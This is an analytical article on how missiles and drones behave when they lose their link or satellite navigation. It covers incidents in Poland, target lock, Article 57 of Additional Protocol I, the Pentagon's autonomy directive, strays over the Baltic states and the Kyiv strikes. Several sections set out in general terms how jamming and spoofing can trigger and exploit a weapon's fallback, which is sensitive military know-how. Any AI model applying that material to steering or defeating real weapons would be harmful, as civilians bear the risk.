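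The missile was a 5V55, made for the Russian-designed S-300 system, which Russia and Ukraine both use. According to *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended* (Amru, 2024), the Associated Press first quoted an American intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. CNN then reported that Ukraine's military had told its allies it had tried to intercept a Russian missile nearby. In the first hours, the stray interceptor looked like a Russian attack on a NATO country, and such a mistake can endanger more people than those the missile lands on.

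Polish prosecutors now think the missile that killed two Poles in Przewodów was most probably Ukrainian and that the strike was an accident, according to RMF24's *Ukraińcy sparaliżowali śledztwo ws. Przewodowa. Nasze wnioski „wpadają w czarną dziurę”*. Ukraine has never confirmed this. Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* reports that experts attributed the missile to Ukrainian air defence in September 2023, but their opinion is classified. The inquiry has been suspended for almost three years because Ukraine hasn't answered Poland's requests for evidence, but the prosecutors have decided not to close it.

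Nobody has publicly explained why the warhead was still live when it reached the ground. If the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, either the mechanism failed or the missile landed before it was set to activate. The first problem would call for a more reliable mechanism, and the second for an earlier trigger.

### Wyryki, 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Polish F-16 and Dutch F-35 fighters were trying to shoot down Russian drones over eastern Poland when a missile hit a house in Wyryki-Wola. The first press account, relayed by Kikot (2025), said that the missile was an AIM-120 from a Polish F-16, that the missile's guidance had failed, and that safety mechanisms had kept it from exploding.

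A year later, prosecutors found that an F-35 had fired the missile, an AIM-9X, and that its warhead had exploded when it hit the house, according to TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa*. The earlier account, which would have been a good example of a munition failing safely, was therefore wrong. The missile damaged two cars and buildings belonging to three families, but nobody was hurt.

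The prosecutors closed the case because the commander and pilots had acted within their powers. They called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of responding to the threat, according to hromadske's English account, *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Whether it was unavoidable depends on what went wrong, which the prosecutors haven't said publicly.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) recalls that, two weeks after the incident, the news site Onet reported a technical fault. Onet's sources said the missile had turned downwards almost immediately after launch. They suggested that it had a problem with its gyroscope or fins, or had lost the target's radar signature. The last suggestion fits an AIM-120, which uses radar, much better than an AIM-9X, which homes on heat.

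If Onet's description of the flight is right, a self-destruct timer set for a normal miss might have run out too late to save the house. The missile would have needed to detect that it was off course and disarm or destroy itself within seconds. Letting the drones through was also risky. Roman Polko, a Polish general, told Rzeczpospolita that they could have flown on to arms factories or blocks of flats in Lublin.

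The fighters fired three missiles that night. Months later, in April 2026, military police secured a fragment, probably from a missile fired at the drones, in an orchard in Jarosławiec, according to TVP Info's *Szczątki rakiety w Jarosławcu* (2026). The police said it posed no danger.

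## Finishing an attack after the operator is cut off

A munition that has lost its target needs some way to end its flight, but a drone that has lost its operator can carry on with the attack if it can still see its target. Many Ukrainian drones now do this with target lock, according to an August 2026 Business Insider article summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Zhluktenko, the former drone operator, told Business Insider that target lock was "very useful".

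### What target lock does

An attack with target lock has four steps:

1. The operator finds a target in the drone's video and marks it.
2. The software tracks the marked object and adjusts the drone's course to follow it.
3. If the video or the command link fails, the drone keeps steering towards the object.
4. The drone hits the object, or its tracker loses it.

Drones differ in how much the operator does after marking the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says the operator of the LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone, controls only its speed in the final phase. The ministry also says one company has automated 95% of an interceptor drone's attack, leaving the operator to pick the target and give the order.

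An industry source quoted in Defense Mirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* says that Russian drones with a similar function keep pursuing a marked target through jamming or loss of video. They recognise visual contrast, such as the outline of a vehicle. Tracking an outline is enough to follow a truck, but not to detect a child walking up to it.

The lock can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes an apparent case in footage from January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but hit a pile of debris.

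### Why it became common

Crews want target lock mainly because of jamming, but the lock also helps when a link fails for other reasons. Starlink cuts service to drones flying faster than a limit somewhere between 130 and 161 kilometres an hour, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns*. The Hornet can hit a target at 200 kilometres an hour, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If the limit applies to the Hornet's terminal, a fast attack could break the link even without jamming.

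The best-known figures on hit rates come from CSIS, an American think tank, which estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only if ordinary drones succeed about 20% of the time. At 10%, the improvement is seven- to eightfold.

These figures don't isolate the effect of a lost link, because the software also makes up for pilots' lack of skill. CSIS cautions that the strikes are not very precise. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", which includes anyone standing next to the target, rather than at a specific point on it.

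Even so, the figures support a humanitarian argument for target lock. At a 15% success rate, a crew launches an average of 6.7 drones per hit, and 5.7 of them fail. At 75%, it launches 1.3, and 0.3 fail. The enemy shoots down some of the failed drones and others crash in empty fields, but each carries an explosive charge that may land somewhere the crew did not intend. A drone that crashes when it loses its signal is therefore not necessarily safer for civilians than one that completes its attack.

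In March 2025, AI-guided drones made up only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, or roughly 10,000 drones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise this to at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million. Ukraine had not published a target, and her estimate of what it wanted to buy doesn't show how many AI-guided drones reached the front.

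CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes an attack by a unit of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade. A reconnaissance drone spotted a Russian vehicle, and the unit launched an attack drone about 20 kilometres away. The link to the attack drone was unreliable, but it stayed locked on to the vehicle and dived at it. Other drones then confirmed the hit.

### The lost chance to call off the strike

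An operator who loses the link can no longer stop the attack if a civilian appears. How much this matters depends on when the link fails. In the earlier example of a drone diving at 30 metres a second, an operator with a perfect link had to notice a civilian at least 1.9 seconds before impact to abort in time. A link failure later than that makes no difference, because it is already too late to abort.

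The risk to civilians grows quickly with distance. Suppose civilians arrive at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and come close enough to the target to be hurt. The table shows the chance that one arrives while an operator with a working link could still have called off the attack.

| Distance from target when the link fails | Time to impact | Time in which a working link would have allowed an abort | Chance that a civilian arrives in that time |
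|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.02% |
| 200 m | 7 s | 5 s | 0.8% |
| 300 m | 10 s | 8 s | 1.3% |
| 1 km | 33 s | 31 s | 5% |
| 2 km | 67 s | 65 s | 10% |

These distances are realistic. According to Defense Mirror, early versions of the Russian system could lock on from within 200 metres. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software once recognised targets from 300 metres and now does so at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, or up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A longer range lets a drone lock on before it reaches the heaviest jamming, but it can leave the operator unable to intervene for half a minute or more.

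The risk also depends heavily on location. The 5% in the table rises to 41% on a street where a civilian arrives every minute, but the risk may be close to zero on a track behind the front line that civilians have abandoned.

A crew that loses the link to its attack drone may still be able to see the target. A unit like the one in the Khartiia attack may have a second drone watching it. The second drone's operator could see a civilian walk up to the vehicle and have no way to stop the strike.

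### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, covers this situation. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards a similar duty as customary law, which binds countries that haven't joined the protocol.

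An operator who checked the target before locking on may have done enough. One argument for this view is that armies have always used weapons that nobody can call back. An artillery shell can be in the air for a minute, about twice as long as a drone takes to cover its last kilometre at 30 metres a second, and nobody thinks this makes artillery illegal. A second argument is that the duty to cancel an attack applies only when a problem "becomes apparent", and an operator whose screen has gone blank has little chance of noticing one.

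A gunner knows roughly where a shell will land, but a locked drone follows an object, so its operator may not know where it will strike. A truck driving at 15 metres a second covers 500 metres in the 33 seconds that the drone needs for its last kilometre. An operator could lock onto the truck on an open road and have the drone hit it outside a school.

Checking the target earlier therefore covers only part of Article 57. The operator can establish that the truck is military, which will probably still be true half a minute later, although its crew might surrender in the meantime. The operator can only estimate who will be near the truck when the drone arrives. On an empty road that estimate may be good enough, but in a town it quickly goes out of date.

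Losing the link is also a weak excuse if the crew expected it. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. A crew that knows its links usually fail a kilometre from the target has chosen a weapon it probably won't be able to stop after that point, so before locking on it has to consider what could happen during the rest of the flight. Agreements such as the 1996 land mine protocol define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. That definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how much military effectiveness a crew should give up to protect civilians.

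The crew with a second drone overhead is the hardest case, because the civilian is then apparent to someone who wants to cancel the attack but can't. It seems unreasonable to say the operator breaks the law at that moment by failing to do something impossible. If there was a breach, it came earlier, when someone chose to use a weapon that had neither an abort function that works under jamming nor a lock that expires.

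A lock could expire after a set number of seconds without a link, or when the target leaves a set area. With a 10-second limit, a drone flying at 30 metres a second could finish an attack if it lost its link within 300 metres of the target, but would have to break off if the link failed farther away. This limit would preserve most of the lock's benefit for crews that lose their signal just before impact, but much less of it for crews facing a jammer that blocks the whole last kilometre.

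The Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, can lock onto and intercept a target by itself after a person confirms the attack, but it destroys itself if the link breaks, according to UNIAN. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore save the target drone. In contrast, some Russian drones that defences knock off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be, according to Beskrestnov in Stanovych (2026).

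### The American rule on lost communications

From 2012 to 2023, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, had an explicit rule for this situation. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

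This rule permits target lock, which means a drone that loses its link may finish attacking the truck its operator marked but may not switch to a different truck. Under the rule, the operator's earlier choice is sufficient, and the weapon doesn't have to stop if civilians arrive.

It is also difficult to guarantee, because a drone whose tracker switches to the wrong truck is attacking something nobody selected.

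The Department of Defense dropped the clause when it replaced the directive in January 2023. The two versions differ in several ways that matter for a weapon that has lost its communication link.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
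| If the weapon can't stay within those limits | End the attack or seek operator input | End the attack or obtain operator input |
| What testing should provide | Measures that "ensure" the weapon works as intended | "Sufficient confidence" that it does |

The deletion matters less than it appears to, because both versions of the directive require the same kind of review for a drone that would choose new targets after losing its link. The 2012 version didn't absolutely ban such a drone, since it let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard categories. Under the 2023 version, the drone has an autonomous mode and normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it.

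The 2023 version also added a limit on area, which is useful for target lock. If a marked truck drives out of the area the commander intended, the weapon must end the attack or get new input from the operator. Without a link, it can't get new input, so it must end the attack. This works only if somebody has given the software a boundary. The requirement also doesn't stop the attack if the truck stays inside the boundary and parks next to a bus.

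Human Rights Watch criticised other changes in 2023. It said that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", and that the new definition of an unintended engagement seems to cover only force used against the wrong target, not other unintended harm. The first criticism is fair. The second is less convincing, because the new definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". Harm to people standing next to the right truck could therefore still count as an unintended engagement if it goes beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

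The reviews have been rare or secret. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

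The directive is being revised again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that rapidly updating the directive would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if it cut back testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego credits the present directive with ensuring, among other things, that weapons "allow for termination". In practice, that depends on what a weapon does when it has no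 link to its operator. Just Security argues for more precise definitions instead of a complete rewrite. A revision could also restore the one-sentence clause from 2012.

Other American policy is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and fully autonomous systems if the speed of future wars requires them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A person needs a link to monitor a distant weapon, so a system in which AI initiates actions needs a rule for lost communications even more than one in which a person starts every attack.

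### Weapons that choose by type of object

With target lock, the operator picks a particular truck. A drone can instead carry software that looks for any truck, or any tank of a certain model. Such a drone needs no link to choose its target, so losing the link changes little about what it does.

Under the 2023 directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group of targets, which an operator can select for a semi-autonomous weapon, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. An operator who launches a drone with the instruction to hit any military truck has therefore launched an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the type of target.

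Some cases are close to this line. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that when some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields lost their signal, their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. The planners had chosen the airfields and knew that bombers were parked there. Those bombers could reasonably be called a specific group, much like a formation of tanks, but it would be harder to say that of trucks on a public road.

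The Hornet shows how small the technical difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. Euromaidan Press says that it can find targets and home in on them by itself, and that its operator only approves the ones it proposes. It is still semi-autonomous under the American definition, as long as the operator makes the decision. But if the software can already find and attack a target, the approval requirement may be all that keeps it from doing both alone. Whether the drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous then depends on what it does when it loses its link before getting approval.

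Zhluktenko told Business Insider that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a significant degree. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, expects robots to carry out "practically autonomous" operations in combat within 12 months.

Russia may already have gone further by using a drone that selected its own target and killed three people, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI software, in the wreckage. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read the code that defined what the drone looked for.

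The computer alone doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone with target lock could carry the same equipment. The readable software is better evidence because it could show whether the drone needed an operator's approval before attacking, but investigators would still have to establish which mode the drone was in during the strike. If it was selecting its own target, an intact link might not have saved the three people unless someone was watching and could overrule the drone.

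A weapon of this kind can be much more dangerous in a city than at the front, even if its software works equally well in both. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 10% of civilian trucks for military ones. On a supply road with 95 military trucks and 5 civilian ones, it would flag 86 trucks on average, of which less than 1% would be civilian. On a city road with 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones, it would flag 14 on average, of which 68% would be civilian.

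An operator with a working link could reject many of the false matches. Once the link is lost, the main protection is to keep the drone away from places where most of the trucks are civilian. That requires the drone to know its location, which jamming can also prevent.

Target lock avoids much of this problem because a person has looked at the particular truck. If the tracker loses that truck, the software can treat the target as lost. Class-based software can continue the attack, because any other truck it recognises also matches its target class.

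### What a treaty would have to settle

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The talks run by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary. The United States opposed negotiating one and had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. A drone that picks any truck it recognises, with nobody able to intervene, would probably fall under the first ban. It is less clear whether that ban would cover target lock, because a person selects the target but may have no control over the last half-minute of the attack.

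If the treaty required human control only over the choice of target, target lock would be legal even if the link failed. In its 2021 recommendations, the ICRC goes further and calls for people to be able to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. An operator can't do that through a jammed link, so under that standard a locked drone would have to end the attack by itself when it lost contact, as the Blaze does. Ukrainian crews would then lose the function they adopted to get through jamming.

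## Jamming and spoofing that set off the fallback

An enemy can also use jamming to exploit the fallbacks of drones other than the Blaze. An enemy who can make a drone lose its target or communication link can choose when the fallback starts and, if the fallback is predictable, also knows what the drone will do next.

### An enemy who picks the moment

Every autonomous weapon has a set of actions that its software is permitted to carry out without fresh human input. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that this set "can become a target" under electronic attack. The enemy can attack it by taking away the signals on which the permissions depend, without breaking into the software.

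Jamming changes how designers should estimate risk, because it makes signal loss more likely in particular places. Suppose a drone flies 1,000 kilometres, 10 of them over a town. If its satellite navigation fails at a random point, there is a 1% chance that the fallback starts over the town. If the town has a jammer, the fallback may start there on every flight. In a war, jammers tend to be located around refineries, ports and capital cities, so armed drones often lose their signals near the places where a bad fallback can do the most damage.

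| Fallback | What an enemy can gain by triggering it |
|---|---|
| Return home | A flight path that leads to the crew |
| Land at once | A fairly intact drone to study |
| Hover or circle | A target that stays in one area |
| Destroy itself | One drone fewer, without firing a shot |
| Fly on by estimating its position | A growing chance that it misses |

Keeping the fallback secret helps only until the enemy recovers a drone and reads its software, as Ukrainian investigators did with the unencrypted code of a Russian one. Designers could also make the fallback random. If a jammed drone turns back half the time and otherwise flies on, a jammer can't reliably stop it, but the drone's own crew and air traffic controllers can't predict what it will do.

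### The drone that Iran captured in 2011

The best-known claim of an aircraft being captured through its fallback concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. On 4 December 2011, Iran announced it had brought one down in the east of the country. Days later, state television showed an aircraft that looked nearly intact. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over western Afghanistan the week before.

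An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had first jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and had then sent false satellite signals. The drone supposedly landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said its underside was damaged because the two places differed in height by a few metres. American officials attributed the loss of the drone to a malfunction.

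The engineer's story explains why the airframe survived so well, but a malfunction that ended in a slow, flat descent could also explain it. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to forge than civilian ones. In a 2012 test in New Mexico, University of Texas researchers used false signals to move a small helicopter drone off its position. That drone relied on civilian signals, so the test doesn't show that Iran could have done the same to an RQ-170.

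The American explanation is also incomplete. If the drone's fallback was to return to base, losing the link should have sent it back to Afghanistan, so something else must also have failed. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the dispute.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Finland

Much more is public about the Ukrainian drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2026. Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland. In March, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours, according to Military Times. Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026) reported that Finland's first crash followed that weekend, and that police said the drone carried an unexploded warhead.

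The main incidents below come from those two reports, Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026), and a list by Estonia's defence minister in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026).

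| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Varėna district, Lithuania | A drone crashed after flying over Belarus |
| 25 March | Krāslava region, Latvia | A drone exploded about ten minutes after radar detected it |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia | A drone hit a power station's chimney |
| 29 March | Near Kouvola, Finland | Two drones crashed |
| 31 March | Lake Peipus and Hammaste, Estonia | Two drones crashed |
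| 7 May | Rēzekne, Latvia | A drone came down at an oil depot |
| 19 May | Southern Estonia | A Romanian fighter shot down a drone |
| 3 June | Rõuge, Estonia | A drone turned up on the ground |
| 24 August | Aakre, Estonia | Debris turned up; the crash date is unknown |
| 11 November | All three Baltic states | At least four drones entered their airspace |

The physical damage was small. The Auvere plant kept running, the Latvian depot's tanks were empty, and none of the reports mentions a death or an injury. The Rēzekne incident did much more political damage, leading Latvia's defence minister and prime minister to resign, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). A false alarm also stopped traffic at Helsinki's airport for three hours on 15 May over suspected drones that nobody found, according to a Reuters report in Japan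 Today.

The Estonian minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones in the country's airspace on 12 days. Most stayed for only minutes. Six came down, including the one that the Romanian jet shot down.

That is a small share of the drones that flew nearby. The Finnish armed forces estimated that Ukraine used about 2,500 drones against targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in roughly one week of late March, according to Interia's *Sojusznik z NATO upomniał Ukrainę w kwestii dronów*. Even if Ukraine had launched no others all year, 39 would be under 2% of the total. The true number of entries may be higher because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

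### Redirection, drift or a bad route

Ukraine and Lithuania say Russia redirects the drones on purpose. bb.lv's *Эксперты выяснили, почему украинские дроны прилетают и взрываются в Латвии* (2026) relays a technical account of this from experts who spoke to The Telegraph. They said a powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, blocks the drone's satellite navigation. The drone then searches for a signal, picks up a false one and "corrects" its course to the west. If so, Russia is exploiting the fallback itself, because the drone searches only when it has lost its position.

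A transmitter in Kaliningrad is an unlikely source of the interference in the Estonian cases. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a transmitter on a 100-metre mast can't normally reach a drone flying at 100 metres from more than about 80 kilometres away. Eastern Estonia is hundreds of kilometres from Kaliningrad. A transmitter near St Petersburg is more plausible, and according to Interia, Finnish authorities have reported Russian electronic warfare bases there.

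The Finnish newspaper Iltalehti went further, citing NATO sources who said that Russia was trying to steer drones into power grids, transport systems and military bases in the Baltic states and Finland, according to *Армія РФ навмисно направляє українські дрони над країнами Балтії та Фінляндії*. The sources are anonymous, and the Estonian list gives their claim little support. Of the six drones that came down in Estonia, only the one at Auvere hit such a target.

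Russia may be protecting its ports without caring where the drones go. Military Times left this possibility open, and most Western officials it cited in March described the incidents as accidents. A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its own motion, as Ivo Vaicis of Riga Technical University explains in Jauns.lv's *Почему военные дроны могут резко изменить траекторию*, but the errors add up. A speed error of 2 metres per second puts a drone 7 kilometres off after an hour. The Auvere plant is 2 kilometres from the Russian border and less than 50 from Ust-Luga, so ordinary drift could have brought a drone there.

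Drift of that size can't explain the Varėna drone. Ukraine says its drones use Russian airspace to reach their targets, and Varėna is about 300 kilometres from the nearest part of mainland Russia. A drone drifting at 2 metres per second would need 42 hours to cover that distance, so this one must have had a badly wrong position, heading or route. The same is true of a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November before entering Estonia near Krabi, and Herem says nobody has a substantiated explanation for that flight.

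Human error is also possible, and Herem lists mistakes in a drone's settings among the possible causes. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and over that distance a one-degree heading error puts a drone 17 kilometres off course. The Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that Ukraine had sent attack drones towards Finland by mistake and had itself warned Helsinki. That report deserves some caution because it is cited here second-hand from the Russian state broadcaster's website (Миронов, *В Финляндии заявили о готовности сбивать залетевшие украинские беспилотники*).

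Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Ukraine and the Baltic governments deny it. Herem concedes that the recovered wreckage can't prove Ukraine right or wrong, but argues that 39 short crossings among thousands of flights don't look like a planned corridor.

The incidents probably don't all have the same cause. A drone's designers need to know whether its receiver lost the satellite signal or accepted a false one, because a false signal may not trigger the fallback at all. Whether Russia meant to send drones into NATO countries is a separate question that matters a great deal to diplomats.

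### Did Ukraine change the fallback?

In April, Estonia's military intelligence chief said the country had recommended that Ukraine use attack corridors that avoid the Estonian border, according to ERR News' *Estonia 'recommends' Ukraine uses different drone attack corridors after airspace breaches*. In May, Hanno Pevkur, then defence minister, also mentioned "kill switches" that would destroy a drone if it left its course. He said Estonia and Ukraine had reviewed the measures already under discussion, according to ERR News' *Estonia expects Ukraine to improve drone control after airspace breaches* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Send Air Defense Experts to Baltic states* likewise describes the switch as a possibility, not as something Ukraine had fitted.

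In June, Romania's defence minister, Radu Miruță, suggested a similar measure for naval drones, according to *Romania Pushes for Self-Destruct Protocol for Ukrainian Naval Drones* (Orlova, 2026). The drones would self-destruct about 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the Romanian coast if they lost contact.

Ukraine has announced no such change. ERR News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy promises to work with Estonia in countering stray drones* reported that when a journalist in Estonia asked Volodymyr Zelenskyy whether Ukraine planned to do anything about straying drones, he offered to send experts and said he could not give all the details. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent about "daily contact" with Baltic allies but wouldn't say what measures they were discussing. Ukraine may have changed the software quietly, since announcing a new fallback would help Russia exploit it. But drones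 were still entering Estonia on 27 November, so if it did, the change hasn't solved the problem.

A kill switch would fail to stop some of the drones it is meant to stop. An automatic switch has to compare the drone's position with its planned course, and a spoofed drone can calculate that it is on course while it is flying over Latvia. A switch triggered by an operator needs a working link hundreds of kilometres from the launch site. Romania's version also needs a position fix, because a boat that has lost both contact and satellite navigation may be unable to determine that it is 12 miles from the coast.

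Making drones destroy themselves when jammed could also prevent many successful Ukrainian strikes. Suppose Russia jams the satellite navigation of 1,000 drones, and 500 still hit their targets while 20 stray into other countries. If every jammed drone destroyed itself, Ukraine would prevent the 20 incursions but lose the 500 hits.

Neighbouring governments disagree about how much of this risk they should bear. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the falling drones an acceptable price, according to European Pravda's *Drones falling on NATO member states' territory is an acceptable price* (2026). The article also reports that up to 60% of Russia's exported oil passes through the Gulf of Finland. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, told Kyiv that even drones that stray through negligence deserve condemnation, according to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, as relayed by Mail.ru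 News.

### Kyiv, 2 and 3 December 2026

Ukraine jammed Russian drones over Kyiv, and Russia had chosen the fallback for them. On 2 December, Russia launched around 30 jet-powered drones at the city in five hours, according to UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones*. Most resembled the Geran-5, a new model. The attack caused fires in homes and damaged the German embassy and a theatre building near the National Opera, RBC-Ukraine reported. Another strike hit the Oasis shopping centre the next day.

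The death toll rose over the following days. Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said 13 civilians had been killed over the two days, according to Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine*. UA.News' *Russian Geran-5 drones may disappear from radar by changing their flight altitude* (2026) reports 10 deaths for 2 December and five at the shopping centre, a total of 15.

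During the first attack, Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that two electronic "domes" protected Kyiv, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026) quoted him as saying that Russia was therefore hitting the city virtually "at random" with drones that guided themselves.

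This could sound as if Ukrainian jamming had sent drones into buildings, and Beskrestnov issued a correction that evening. He wrote that jamming can't shoot down or steer a Shahed, the Ukrainian name for these drones. The standard procedure for any Shahed that loses its target to jamming is to search until the fuel runs out. He said the procedure that day was "deliberately different". Racurs' *Сьогодні росіяни застосували інший алгоритм «шахедів»* carries the same wording from his Facebook page.

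RBC-Ukraine says the standard procedure is to circle in search of a signal. If so, "losing the target" would mean that the drone can no longer navigate to the target's coordinates, not that a camera has lost sight of the target.

Russia may have changed the procedure to give Ukrainian crews less time to shoot the drone down. According to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026), the Geran-5 cruises at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour, can fly for almost two hours and starts about 400 kilometres from Kyiv. It therefore reaches the city in 40 to 53 minutes with roughly an hour of fuel left. Crews would have that hour to shoot it down if it circled, but almost no time if it dived as soon as it lost its position. Diving also means that its 90-kilogram charge may explode wherever it comes down.

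Russian officials said Ukrainian jamming was causing drones to fall on civilian targets. Beskrestnov called this false. According to Fakti.bg, he argued that an altimeter inside the drone controls its height and that jamming can't disable it.

Even if jamming doesn't make drones drop out of the sky, it can affect where they come down. By Beskrestnov's own account, the jamming kept drones from reaching their programmed targets, so some presumably hit buildings they would otherwise have missed. Russia is still responsible for sending armed drones to a city where it had to expect heavy jamming. If Beskrestnov is right about the new procedure, Russia also decided in advance that a drone that couldn't find its target should strike anyway.

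His statement that jamming can't steer a drone also seems to conflict with Ukraine's complaint that Russia steers Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. Both can be true if Russia is spoofing and Ukraine was only jamming, since steering a drone in a chosen direction requires feeding it a false position. The public statements don't include enough detail about either side's equipment to check this.

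Nor can outsiders check whether Russia really changed the procedure. The reports of Beskrestnov's statement include no flight tracks and no software from the wreckage, and he has also said that each crash needs its own investigation. Other explanations fit at least some of the strikes:

- Russia may have aimed at the city centre and the shopping centre.
- Some drones carry Susanin, an image-matching navigation system that works poorly in bad weather. It may have led them to the wrong place.
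- The drones descend near Kyiv to avoid radar, which by itself makes them more likely to hit homes on the outskirts.

Radar tracks would help tell these apart. After losing its signal, a drone should circle if it follows the standard procedure but not if it follows the new one. Readable software from a crashed drone would be better evidence.

### Does restraint create a safe area for the enemy?

If Russia's drones had flown away or destroyed themselves when they lost their signal, Ukraine's jammers would have made Kyiv much safer. An army that restricts its own weapons this way may be giving the enemy the same protection. Oktenli discusses the objection that an enemy who knows a weapon loses permissions under jamming will jam all the time and create a sanctuary.

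The main worry is that a fallback triggered by jamming gives the enemy more reason to jam. Suppose 100 drones attack a supply depot and 60 would hit it without jamming. If the drones have target lock, jamming might reduce the hits to 50. If they must break off when the link fails, jamming reduces the hits to zero. Requiring them to break off therefore raises the number of hits the jammer prevents from 10 to 60, which makes it six times as valuable to the enemy.

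Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that letting a weapon keep its full permissions doesn't defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Oktenli is right about that danger, but the reply doesn't address the incentive for the enemy, who can still buy more jammers, to jam more.

His more useful suggestion is to remove only the permissions that depended on the lost signals. A weapon no longer permitted to attack could still navigate, track the target, move, relay data or return. What it can still do depends on what the enemy has jammed.

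| Function | With only the link jammed | With satellite navigation jammed too |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a track on the target | Yes, while the sensor can see it | Yes, while the sensor can see it |
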